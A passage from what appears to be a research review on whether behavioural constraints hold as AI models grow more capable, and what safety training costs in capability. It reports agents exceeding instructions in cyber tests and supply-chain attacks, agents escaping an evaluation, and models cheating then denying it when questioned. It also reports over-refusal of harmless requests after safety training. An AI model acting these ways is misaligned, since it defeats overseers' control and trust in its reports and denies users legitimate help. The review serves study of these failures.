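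Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell from the models' activations whether a request was harmful, both in chat and with tools. But with tools, this signal had to be considerably stronger before the model refused. Refusals were also easier to break with tools than in chat, both by interfering with the activations and by adding specially optimised text to the prompt.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked only at requests that a model had already refused in chat. They wrote matching versions of each request for finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave five open models tools, such as one that changes a student's grade. Between 10% and 52% of the refused requests led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. Safety reminders in the system prompt helped some models much more than others. The rate was 25% for both Gemma and Mistral with a neutral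 prompt, and the reminders cut it to 3% for Gemma but only to 23% for Mistral.

Some of this gap may come from the wording, since the chat versions didn't mention tools and the other versions asked for specific ones. Command R 7B had the lowest figure and used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those uses was unsafe.

A model can even refuse a request in its text while complying through a tool call in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six more advanced models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on requests for data they weren't allowed to access. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden tool call, compared with 7% of Claude's. In one run, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules but also requested the protected records.

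Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the model's final reply, after all its tool calls, and in four of the six subject areas they counted against the model any call to a tool that reads sensitive data. A model that opened the records, recognised the problem and declined to pass them on would therefore count as refusing in words only. Opening the records may still breach privacy, but less seriously than passing them on would.

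Claude's advantage came largely from using tools less often. With a neutral prompt, it avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it used no tools in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, none of the six models avoided forbidden calls more than 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira also tried software that blocked forbidden calls. The models attempted these calls about as often, but leaked less personal data. A developer can therefore limit the damage without relying on the model's training, if someone has worked out which calls to block.

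### Actions that nobody ruled out

Working that out gets harder as models find new ways to reach a goal. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed an incident from one of its cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they couldn't. The agents also had live internet access to download software, but nobody had told them explicitly what else they could or couldn't do with it.

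AISI ran the test 122 times. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Scientific American reports that the test involved seven models, but that 17 of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

AISI regards the incomplete instructions as a possible contributing cause. A weaker model given the same instructions might have done nothing wrong only because it couldn't plan or carry out such actions. Its good record would have been weak evidence of how a stronger model would behave under the same instructions.

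Clearer instructions don't fully solve the problem, as AISI found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The tests ran in a simulation, with the programs that normally block dangerous cyber activity switched off. AISI reported in its summary of 28 September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 result came from a smaller set of tests.

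Help Net Security reports that AISI then tightened the instructions to allow attacks only on local systems it had named. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The character-trained models in the previous section produced similar justifications after RL had rewarded them for harmful answers.

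Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking was an improvement, but it is of little use if the model treats a reply that doesn't answer the question as approval.

The rate of completed attacks depends on both willingness (p in the formula) and skill (s). Sol's rate would also have been 6.3% if it had attempted an attack in 29.2% of runs and succeeded in about a fifth of those attempts. AISI reports that Astra engaged in more unsanctioned activity of several kinds, so p probably rose too, but we can't tell from the completion rates by how much.

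The main limitation, according to AISI, is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same things outside a simulation, where OpenAI's usual safeguards are designed to stop it.

### When the same lapse does more damage

A model that breaks rules no more often than its predecessor can still do more harm if it is better at what it attempts. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* described a simulated company network that AISI had built without deliberate weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take control of the network in every run. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, typically in 43 and 15 hours respectively.

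Suppose each of these models exceeded its instructions and attacked such a network in 1% of its tasks. Sol's attacks would fail, while Astra's would give it control of the network. A test that measured only how often the models attacked would score them the same.

The attack was easier in the simulation than it would be in practice. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

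Longer tasks also give a model more opportunities to break a rule. If the chance of a lapse at each step is q, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one lapse in N steps is

p = 1 − (1 − q)^N

With q at 0.1%, a 20-step task has a 2% chance of a lapse and a 1,000-step task has a 63% chance. These figures assume independent steps, but real steps aren't independent, since a model that has misread its instructions may break the same rule repeatedly. Even so, a developer who measures lapses on short tasks can't assume that the rate per task will be the same on long ones.

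### Do newer models behave better or worse?

OpenAI's recent models are the easiest to compare because both the company and outside testers have published results for successive versions. The table shows that whether constraints hold as the models become more capable depends on the test.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds the user's intent in coding tasks | OpenAI | Less often than Sol | More often than GPT-5.5 | Not compared |
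| Completes an unsanctioned attack in simulation | AISI | 0% (fewer tests) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Goes beyond the authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible | OpenAI | Not compared | 48% | 0% |
| More serious misconduct in simulated coding work | OpenAI | Not compared | Baseline | About half of Sol's rate |

GPT-5.6 appears to have been a step backwards. OpenAI acknowledged that the model was more likely to go beyond what the user intended, but said that the absolute rates remained low. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

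AISI also tested for cheating, which it defined as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve a task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, and that every model in the tests tried at least sometimes. The models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards. A developer who checks honesty only with ordinary questions could miss this, because a model rarely has misconduct of its own to report in ordinary chat.

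OpenAI's and AISI's tests of Astra gave opposing results. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI built a test informed by that incident, on which Sol scored 48% and Astra zero. OpenAI's safety overview also describes a simulation, using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra behaved better than Sol.

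Both sets of results could be right. A developer can correct a failure it knows about and leave similar failures in place, as Anthropic found when training on imitations of the blackmail test did little to improve behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI modelled its test on a known failure, while AISI's simulation offered the model different ways to misbehave. AISI says that finding failures that no earlier model has shown is an open technical problem.

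Some newer models have more clearly done better. GPT-5 Thinking followed OpenAI's Model Spec more often than GPT-4o did, as the first section explained, although GPT-5.4 Thinking did not improve further. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen roughly 40-fold between generations, from minutes to several hours.

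That result concerns people trying to misuse a model, not a model exceeding its instructions by itself. A model can become harder to misuse while behaving worse in long, independent tasks. The same UK government announcement said that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, but less than a year later AISI was investigating an incident of its own.

### Sophistication and disinhibition

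In a January 2026 study, independent researcher Nicholas Osterbur looked for a general relationship between sophistication and disinhibition across more than 50 models. Three judge models rated answers from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. He averaged depth and authenticity into a sophistication score, and transgression, aggression, tribalism and grandiosity into a disinhibition score. He compared about 45 models in each of six conditions, including prompts that added urgency or appealed to authority.

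More sophisticated models tended to be more disinhibited in every condition, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.72. OpenAI's models were less disinhibited than their sophistication predicted in all six conditions, which Osterbur interprets as a sign that the company actively suppresses disinhibition. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was far more disinhibited than predicted in three conditions.

The study hasn't been peer-reviewed. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text that relies heavily on language models, though Osterbur says he used them only for the statistics and marked the sections they wrote. The findings could still be right, but someone else needs to check them, which Osterbur also asks for.

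"Disinhibited" is a strong word for what he measured. The average disinhibition score was 1.54 in the ordinary condition, on a scale that starts at 1, and rose only to 2.38 under urgency. OpenAI's models scored an average of 0.17 points below the prediction. In two of the six conditions, the differences between developers weren't statistically significant.

The two scores may also overlap. The same judges rated all nine dimensions of an answer at once, so a forceful answer might strike them as deeper, more authentic and more aggressive. Authenticity correlated with aggression at 0.81, more strongly than some of the traits that make up disinhibition correlated with each other. Osterbur lists this overlap and the simultaneous ratings among his study's limitations.

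He partly answers this objection by reporting that disinhibition also correlated at 0.60 to 0.71 with results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Neither test's scores depend on his judges' opinions, so the more capable models probably did give answers that the judges found less restrained.

But ability may not be the cause. More capable models are mostly newer, and developers have changed other things about them too. Osterbur noticed that recent models were less formal and hedged less. If developers have been training models to sound more direct, disinhibition scores could rise along with ability without either affecting the other.

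Differences between developers can even reverse the apparent relationship between ability and disinhibition. Suppose one developer's older and newer models score 40 and 50 on ability and 1.4 and 1.3 on disinhibition, while another developer's score 60 and 70 on ability and 1.8 and 1.7 on disinhibition. Each developer's newer model is more capable and less disinhibited than its older one, yet across all four models, ability and disinhibition have a positive correlation of 0.76.

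### Separating a trend from developers' choices

To avoid this mistake, researchers can compare each developer's models with one another. A simple way to write this is

y = a + b · c

where y is the rate of misconduct on a fixed test, c is the model's ability, and a is a separate starting level for each developer. A general trend would make b positive for most developers. If b were positive for some and negative for others, their training choices would be a more likely explanation.

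The tool experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues allows a small comparison of this kind, with size as a rough stand-in for ability. When told to use the tools, the larger Qwen and Gemma models refused less often than the smaller ones, but the larger Llama model refused six times as often as the smaller one. Gupta and colleagues found no clear relationship with size across their five models, and studies of emergent misalignment have also produced conflicting results on size. These results don't rule out a trend among the most advanced models, which are far more capable than any of the open models in the two tool experiments.

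Even a consistent b wouldn't prove that ability was responsible, because successive models also differ in their training. Stronger evidence would come from giving base models of different abilities the same post-training, or from giving one model more or less time to reason. The test would need to be one developers hadn't trained against, with the same safeguards on or off for every model. It should also count attempts separately from successes, because otherwise a model that has only become more skilled will appear less restrained.

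## Does narrow behavioural tuning reduce general capability?

A constraint can also make the model less capable. In published experiments, the loss ranges from nothing measurable to about two thirds of a model's reasoning score. The size of the loss seems to depend at least as much on the training method as on the behaviour being trained.

### Measuring the alignment tax

The alignment tax is the general capability a model loses when its developer trains it to behave well. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

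tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after)

where Φ is the score on a chosen set of general tests. A negative tax means that the model improved.

For example, they used SFT to train Llama-3.1 8B on 10,000 safety examples. Meta had already trained this model to be safe and helpful, so the table shows how much capability it lost from further safety training.

| Test | What it covers | Before | After | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
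| SimpleQA | Hard factual questions | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 22.9 | 24.6 | −1.7 |
| MMLU | Broad knowledge | 71.1 | 70.0 | 1.1 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions, such as word limits | 67.3 | 57.1 | 10.2 |
| HHH | Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness | 86.6 | 87.9 | −1.3 |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with misleading wording | 46.3 | 41.9 | 4.4 |
| Average | | 49.3 | 47.0 | 2.3 |

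The measured capability loss depends on the benchmark, with a drop of one point on MMLU and ten on IFEval. The drop on SimpleQA was only 1.2 points, but the model had few right answers to begin with and lost more than 60% of them.

Scores also depend on how researchers give the test. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, also tested the original Llama-3.1 8B on MMLU, telling it to reply with a single letter, and recorded 59.4% rather than 71.1%. That gap is larger than any capability loss in the table, so before-and-after scores mean little unless they come from the same test setup.

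Small differences in benchmark scores are hard to interpret. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found that the leading models' scores were close together on 29 of them. It also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Askell and colleagues studied the alignment tax in 2021. The following year, OpenAI reported capability losses in InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, and reduced them by mixing some of the original training text into the RL training. Lin and colleagues then carried out what *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls the first comprehensive study of the tax. They found that RL from human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension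 and answering general questions. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which averages the weights from before and after training. The survey defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, but later experiments give some reason to doubt that the loss is inevitable.

### What refusal training does to reasoning

The largest losses come from teaching refusals to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three such models, each with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. They used two datasets, one in which every answer was the same short thought followed by a flat refusal, and another, SafeChain, in which the answers included long reasoning about each request.

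The table gives the results for s1.1-32B. The first three tests cover competition mathematics, science and general mathematics. The last column gives the percentage of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
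| Then trained on short refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The short refusals lowered scores by 31 points on average, more than the 23 points that reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered them by only 7 points but left half of the harmful answers in place. Huang and colleagues concluded that there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off between safety and reasoning when a developer trains for one after the other.

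In their other two models, a larger loss in reasoning did not bring a larger gain in safety. Training LIMO32B on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by 8 points and did not reduce its harmful answers (29.5% before, 30.5% after). DeepSeek32B lost only 1 point on GPQA from the same data and gave somewhat fewer harmful answers. SafeChain's answers came from a larger DeepSeek model, so Huang and colleagues suspected that training examples do less damage when they resemble the model's own writing.

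### The same refusals in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this suspicion. The team includes the lead author of the earlier study, so this isn't an independent replication. They had s1.1-7B, the model they were about to train, rephrase the reasoning and answers from three existing safety datasets in its own words. Where a rewrite rambled or commented on the task, they kept the original text. Then they trained one copy of the model on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones.

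Before this training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original answers | Reasoning, rewritten answers | Safe answers, original | Safe answers, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusals | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

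Rewording the short-refusal examples prevented 30 of the 39 points of damage, and the model still learned to refuse almost as reliably. Most of that loss therefore came from the wording of the examples rather than from refusing itself. The effect was similar in the 32-billion-parameter version, whose reasoning score fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original refusals but only to 60.1% with the rewritten ones.

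Xie and colleagues also report that the more a model's answers to mathematics questions had changed, the more accuracy it had lost. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the two measures partly overlap. A model that has stopped working through problems will give different answers from before and get more of them wrong.

In one run, safety training did not measurably reduce reasoning performance. Xie and colleagues trained a model on the rewritten refusals with a low-rank method, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Its average reasoning score was 59.2%, slightly above the original model's, and 98.7% of its answers to harmful prompts were safe. With the unmodified refusals, the same method produced a model whose safety scores on these prompts were identical to the original's, so the training apparently had no effect. Without a working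 comparison, we can't say how much of the success was due to the rewording.

Low-rank training doesn't always preserve general capability. When Sun and colleagues used it for SFT followed by preference training, Llama's average on the six general tests fell from 49.3 to 32.8, a much larger drop than when they trained all the weights.

Capability may also fall because researchers train for too long. Xie and colleagues needed only ten examples to raise the share of safe answers from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Accuracy fell as they added more of the unmodified refusals. This resembles the overtraining explanation of emergent misalignment, in which most of the harm comes after the model has learned its task.

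Even so, careful training didn't prevent all of the loss in capability. When Xie and colleagues trained all the weights of s1.1-7B, the model scored 9 points lower on reasoning than before, even with the best rewritten dataset.

### Shorter answers

A change of style can leave standard benchmark scores almost unchanged. Warmth training, for example, barely changed most models' scores on MMLU and GSM8K. Brevity is more likely to interfere with capability, because a reasoning model works through problems in the text it writes.

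Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, shortened the reasoning of a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights. They used a second model as a teacher. It came from the same original but reasoned more briefly. At each token, they trained the original towards

original + λ · (teacher − original)

where each term stands for the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. If λ is 1, the target is the teacher itself, and larger values exaggerate the difference between the two. The researchers could also repeat the process, using the shortened model as the next teacher.

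| Version | Fewer tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 30.0% | 19.6% | 80.2% |
| λ = 1.5 | 37% | 41.3% | 30.8% | 85.2% |
| λ = 10 | 51% | 29.6% | 25.0% | 81.6% |
| λ = 2, repeated once | 55% | 29.2% | 25.0% | 81.4% |
| λ = 2, repeated twice | 60% | 14.6% | 15.4% | 75.9% |

Shortening the model's reasoning by more than half did not make it do worse overall, but another round of shortening halved its score on AIME 2024.

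The improvement at λ = 1.5 doesn't show that brevity makes a model better at mathematics. The teacher had trained on 40,000 mathematics problems, so the student could have learned mathematics as well as brevity from it. The tests also capped answers at 16,384 tokens, and the original model averaged 12,602 tokens on AIME 2024, so some of its longer attempts were probably cut off. The collapse in the last row may have happened because the reasoning became too short, or because repeatedly exaggerating the difference between two models damaged the resulting model in other ways.

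### Losses that standard tests miss

General tests mostly consist of questions with one right answer, so they can't show whether a model has become more repetitive. Preference training tends to make models more repetitive, and the RL formula from the first section shows how. Suppose a model is equally likely to write two answers, and 60% of people prefer the first. A common way to turn preferences into rewards sets the difference in reward to the log of the odds, here log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the first answer by e^4.05, or about 58. The model then writes the first answer 98% of the time, although 40% of people prefer the second.

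*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which RL from human feedback substantially reduced the variety of a model's output. It also cites later work that argues the usual objective itself causes this, so better engineering alone won't prevent it. Studies it cites from 2022 and 2023 report that calibration also gets worse. A model is well calibrated if answers to which it assigns a 70% probability of being right are right 70% of the time. Calibration can worsen without changing a model's accuracy score, because the model can still pick the right option just as often.

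Their own experiment measured another hidden loss, in the ability to predict what people do. They collected 10,050 decisions people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. For each decision, they gave a model the history of the game and recorded the probability it assigned to each choice, such as "accept" or "reject". They did this with 120 pairs of open models, each a base model and the same provider's post-trained version, and compared how well the two models' probabilities correlated with the real choices.

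| Setting | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| One-round games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In bargaining games, the typical gap in correlation was 0.22 for the smallest models and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion parameters. The base models also did better when both models received the prompt in the same format.

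The other two rows suggest what had changed. In a single round, people's choices are often close to the game-theory solution, and post-trained models predict them well. Over several rounds, people bluff, retaliate and return favours. Post-trained models were better at predicting the first round of a bargaining game (61 wins to 32), but from the second round on they lost by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues think preference training taught the models to predict behaviour that people approve of rather than what people actually do.

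They also argue that the post-trained models still have the knowledge, since general forgetting would have made them worse at everything. But they couldn't easily draw it out. Even when they asked the models to predict what a human would do, the base models did better in 105 of 108 comparisons. Knowledge that ordinary prompts can't reach is of little use to someone simulating voters or customers with a chatbot.

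The human players all played against language models, usually without knowing it, so they may have behaved somewhat differently than they would against other people. Shapira and colleagues also compared whole post-training pipelines, so the loss can't be traced to any one constraint.

### Has the model lost the ability, or is it withholding it?

A low score can mean that the model no longer knows how to do something, or that it knows but doesn't try. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, then

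score = P(attempts the question) × P(right | attempts it)

Suppose a model gets 90% of mathematics problems right. After safety training, it refuses 30% of the problems but still gets 90% of the rest right. Its score falls by 27 points to 63%, even though it has lost no mathematical ability.

Careless safety training commonly causes over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Xie and colleagues measured it with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. The original s1.1-7B refused none of them. After training on about 1,000 examples from STAR-1 or the short-refusal dataset, it refused about half. With R1-ACT it refused 19%, probably because that dataset also shows the model judging some requests to be harmless. When the researchers trained it on only ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful requests, the model learned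 to refuse but not when to, and it refused 56% of the XSTest questions.

Models trained to refuse certain questions seem to have refused some mathematics problems too. Xie and colleagues found that the trained models kept repeating stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question", which they think explains why the models' answers to mathematics problems shared so little wording with the original model's. If so, part of the fall on MATH500 from 81.4% to 10.2%, after training on short refusals, came from models refusing problems they could still solve.

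A model can also lose accuracy because it stops showing its working. After Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 examples of harmful and harmless requests, its score on the school maths problems in GSM8K fell from 91% to 24%. Its score on MMLU, where it only had to name a letter, fell by less than one point. In one of their examples, a lake has 45 frogs, a second lake has 20% fewer, and the model must give the total. The original approach would be to work out that the second lake has 36 frogs and add the two, giving 81. A model after safety training answered 66 without any working. It also skipped the working on another problem, though it got that one right. These examples suggest that the maths score fell because the model had stopped using the method that made it accurate, though its knowledge may have been intact.

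This explanation works less well for Llama-3.1 8B, which fell from 87% to 21% on GSM8K and also lost 13 points on MMLU. Models aren't allowed to show their working on MMLU, so leaving it out can't explain the lower score there.

Users are served equally badly whether a model has lost an ability or is withholding it, but withheld ability should be easier for a developer to recover. A developer can check for withheld ability by counting refusals separately from wrong answers, and by testing whether the score recovers when the prompt asks for each step or includes a few worked examples.

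### Removing the part of an update that does harm

If safety training damages general ability by changing weights that both depend on, a developer could try to make only the changes that safety needs. Sun and colleagues try this with orthogonal gradient projection. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, showing how a tiny increase in that weight would change the model's error on some data. Ordinary training moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient.

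The method works as follows.

1. Choose a small dataset for each ability to protect. The researchers used one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and found 100 to 200 examples of each sufficient.
2. Calculate the gradient on each dataset. These gradients are the directions in which small changes to the weights affect the protected abilities most.
3. Convert them into directions of length one at right angles to each other, u₁, u₂ and so on.
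4. Calculate the safety gradient g and subtract its projection onto each protected direction, as Ma and colleagues did to separate yielding from updating:

   g̃ = g − Σ_j (g · u_j) u_j

5. Update the weights with g̃ instead of g, and recalculate the protected directions every few steps, because they shift as the model changes.

Suppose a model has two weights, the protected direction is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−3, 4). Moving against this gradient would increase the first weight, which would increase the error on the protected data. Projection replaces the gradient with (0, 4), so the first weight doesn't change and the safety update keeps 80% of its original length.

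The protection is only approximate. For a small step Δθ, the error on a protected dataset changes by roughly the dot product of its gradient and Δθ, which is zero when the two are at right angles. The changes this approximation leaves out can add up over thousands of steps.

Sun and colleagues used SFT followed by preference training to compare projection with two older remedies. The table gives simple averages of the six general tests and of four safety tests, where higher is better.

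| Version | Llama, general | Llama, safety | Qwen, general | Qwen, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 49.3 | 62.7 | 56.9 | 55.8 |
| Ordinary safety training | 43.1 | 79.7 | 51.8 | 88.4 |
| Merged with the original weights | 48.2 | 72.7 | 54.5 | 77.6 |
| General data mixed in | 48.0 | 69.2 | 54.1 | 73.7 |
| Projection | 47.9 | 80.0 | 55.0 | 87.8 |

All three remedies (merging, projection and mixing in general data) recovered most of the ability that Llama had lost. Qwen recovered less, regaining slightly under half of what it had lost when general data was mixed in. Merging and mixing also gave up much of the safety gain, while projection kept nearly all of it on average. Projection lengthened an SFT-only training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, but mixing in general data took just over 4 hours.

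Some losses remained. Llama's IFEval score was still almost 10 points below the original model's, and it resisted harmful requests from the WildChat test set less well than after ordinary safety training (45.8 against 59.4). Qwen's MMLU score was 70.6 with projection and 72.1 without it.

The choice of protected data also matters. With preference training alone, protecting only helpfulness left Qwen's SimpleQA score at 1.9, below the original 3.3. Protecting only truthfulness restored it to 3.2 but lowered the IFEval score. Someone training a model to be polite would therefore have to guess in advance which abilities the training might damage.

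Sun and colleagues summarise their results differently, with an "average gain" that rises from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. This is the average percentage change across all ten tests, so tests with very low scores have a very large effect on it. SimpleQA, where projection raised the score from 0.3 to 3.3 out of 100, accounts for more than the whole rise. Without it, the average gain would have fallen from 31.4% to 28.6%. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual scores, which support the method better than the average does.

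Projection also discards help. If the safety gradient in the two-weight example were (3, 4), moving against it would reduce the error on the protected data as well, yet the formula would still remove the 3. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, a different team, avoid this by changing the safety gradient g_s only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient g_r:

g̃_s = g_s − [ min(0, g_s · g_r) / |g_r|² ] · g_r

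When the two gradients agree, g_s · g_r is positive, so the minimum is zero and the projection changes nothing. The method applies the projection during RL in which every training step also rewards correct reasoning, and it favours reasoning examples that conflict least with safety. The team reports better safety without a loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 to 671 billion weights. Rewarding reasoning throughout training would probably have prevented some loss of reasoning even without the projection. As before, the mathematical guarantee holds only for very small steps.

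### Training only the parts with the least conflict

Cai and colleagues chose which parts of the model to train instead of correcting every update. They worked with attention heads, the components in each layer that weight earlier words by their relevance to the current one. A model of this size has hundreds or more, and some matter much more for general ability than others.

For each head h, they first measured how strongly safety and general ability pull its weights in opposite directions:

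O(h) = [ 1 − cos(g_safe, g_gen) ] / 2

This is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are opposed. They then switched the head off and recorded how much this changed the model's accuracy on general questions and its refusals of harmful ones. After ranking all the heads on each effect from 0 to 1, they combined the ranks R into a measure of how much general ability depends on the head:

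S(h) = exp[ R_gen(h) − R_safe(h) ]

The conflict score is O(h) · S(h). Suppose one head's gradients have a cosine of −0.6, and the head ranks 0.9 for general ability and 0.2 for safety. Its score is 0.8 × e^0.7, or 1.6. A second head has a cosine of 0.2 and ranks 0.3 for general ability and 0.8 for safety, so its score is 0.4 × e^−0.5, or 0.24. The method would train the second head but not the first.

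The researchers trained only the lowest-scoring quarter of heads and compared this with training all heads, a random quarter, and the highest-scoring quarter. They measured general ability as the average of four knowledge and mathematics tests, and safety as the average of three sets of harmful prompts.

| Heads trained | Llama, general | Llama, safety | Qwen, general | Qwen, safety | Mistral, general | Mistral, safety |
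|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 67.2 | 76.9 | 57.3 | 35.5 | 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 | 90.6 | 49.9 | 88.7 | 26.1 | 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 | 70.5 | 78.6 | 30.9 | 66.1 |
| Most conflict | 56.0 | 91.8 | 54.8 | 77.3 | 19.3 | 70.2 |
| Least conflict | 61.3 | 92.6 | 73.3 | 81.5 | 32.5 | 65.1 |

General ability fell least in all three models when only the low-conflict heads were trained. But much of the benefit came from training fewer heads. Training a random quarter of the heads avoided between half and three quarters of the loss, and choosing the low-conflict quarter instead preserved another 2 to 4 points. The conflict score was more useful for identifying heads to avoid than heads to train, particularly in Qwen, where training the high-conflict quarter lowered general ability by 22 points, compared with less than 4 for the low-conflict quarter.

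Cai and colleagues' claim that the method reduces the loss without compromising safety holds for Llama, but Qwen and Mistral ended up 7 to 8 points less safe than when the researchers trained every head. Even in the best versions, mathematics scores on GSM8K fell from 87% to 77% for Llama and from 28% to 19% for Mistral.

Training the low-conflict heads while also projecting out conflicting gradients worked better still. The loss of general ability fell to 1.3 points in Llama and 2.7 in Qwen, and Mistral improved by a point. Safety stayed within about 3 points of the level reached by training those heads without the projection. Some of this success may be specific to the tests, because the researchers used MMLU questions to find the conflicts and then used MMLU again, along with three other tests, to measure the result. They also found that the pattern of conflicts changes with the subject,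 so selecting heads based on general knowledge may not protect programming or creative writing.

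## Do users and competitors undo a developer's constraints?

A developer can remove a constraint that works in order to please customers or keep up with rivals. OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's tone several times since April 2025 after users complained, though some wanted more warmth and others wanted less flattery and reassurance. In one experiment, just over half of people chose the model that took their side. But competing developers haven't all relaxed their constraints. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became less likely to comply with requests to argue for violence and abuse, while Google's became far more likely to comply.

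### How users reshaped ChatGPT

After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flattering, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A small increase in the weight on approval can be enough to make a model flatter users more often than not. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality score plus w times its approval score, and a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than an honest one on quality but 0.5 higher on approval. The flattering answer's reward is then 0.05 lower than the honest one's if w is 0.5, and 0.05 higher if w is 0.7. With β at 0.1 and even odds before training, the RL formula from the first section implies that the model gives the flattering answer 38% of the time when w is 0.5 and 62% when w is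 0.7.

Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. A small group of users tried it and liked it, while some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. The user test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to hold back releases over personality problems even when user tests look good.

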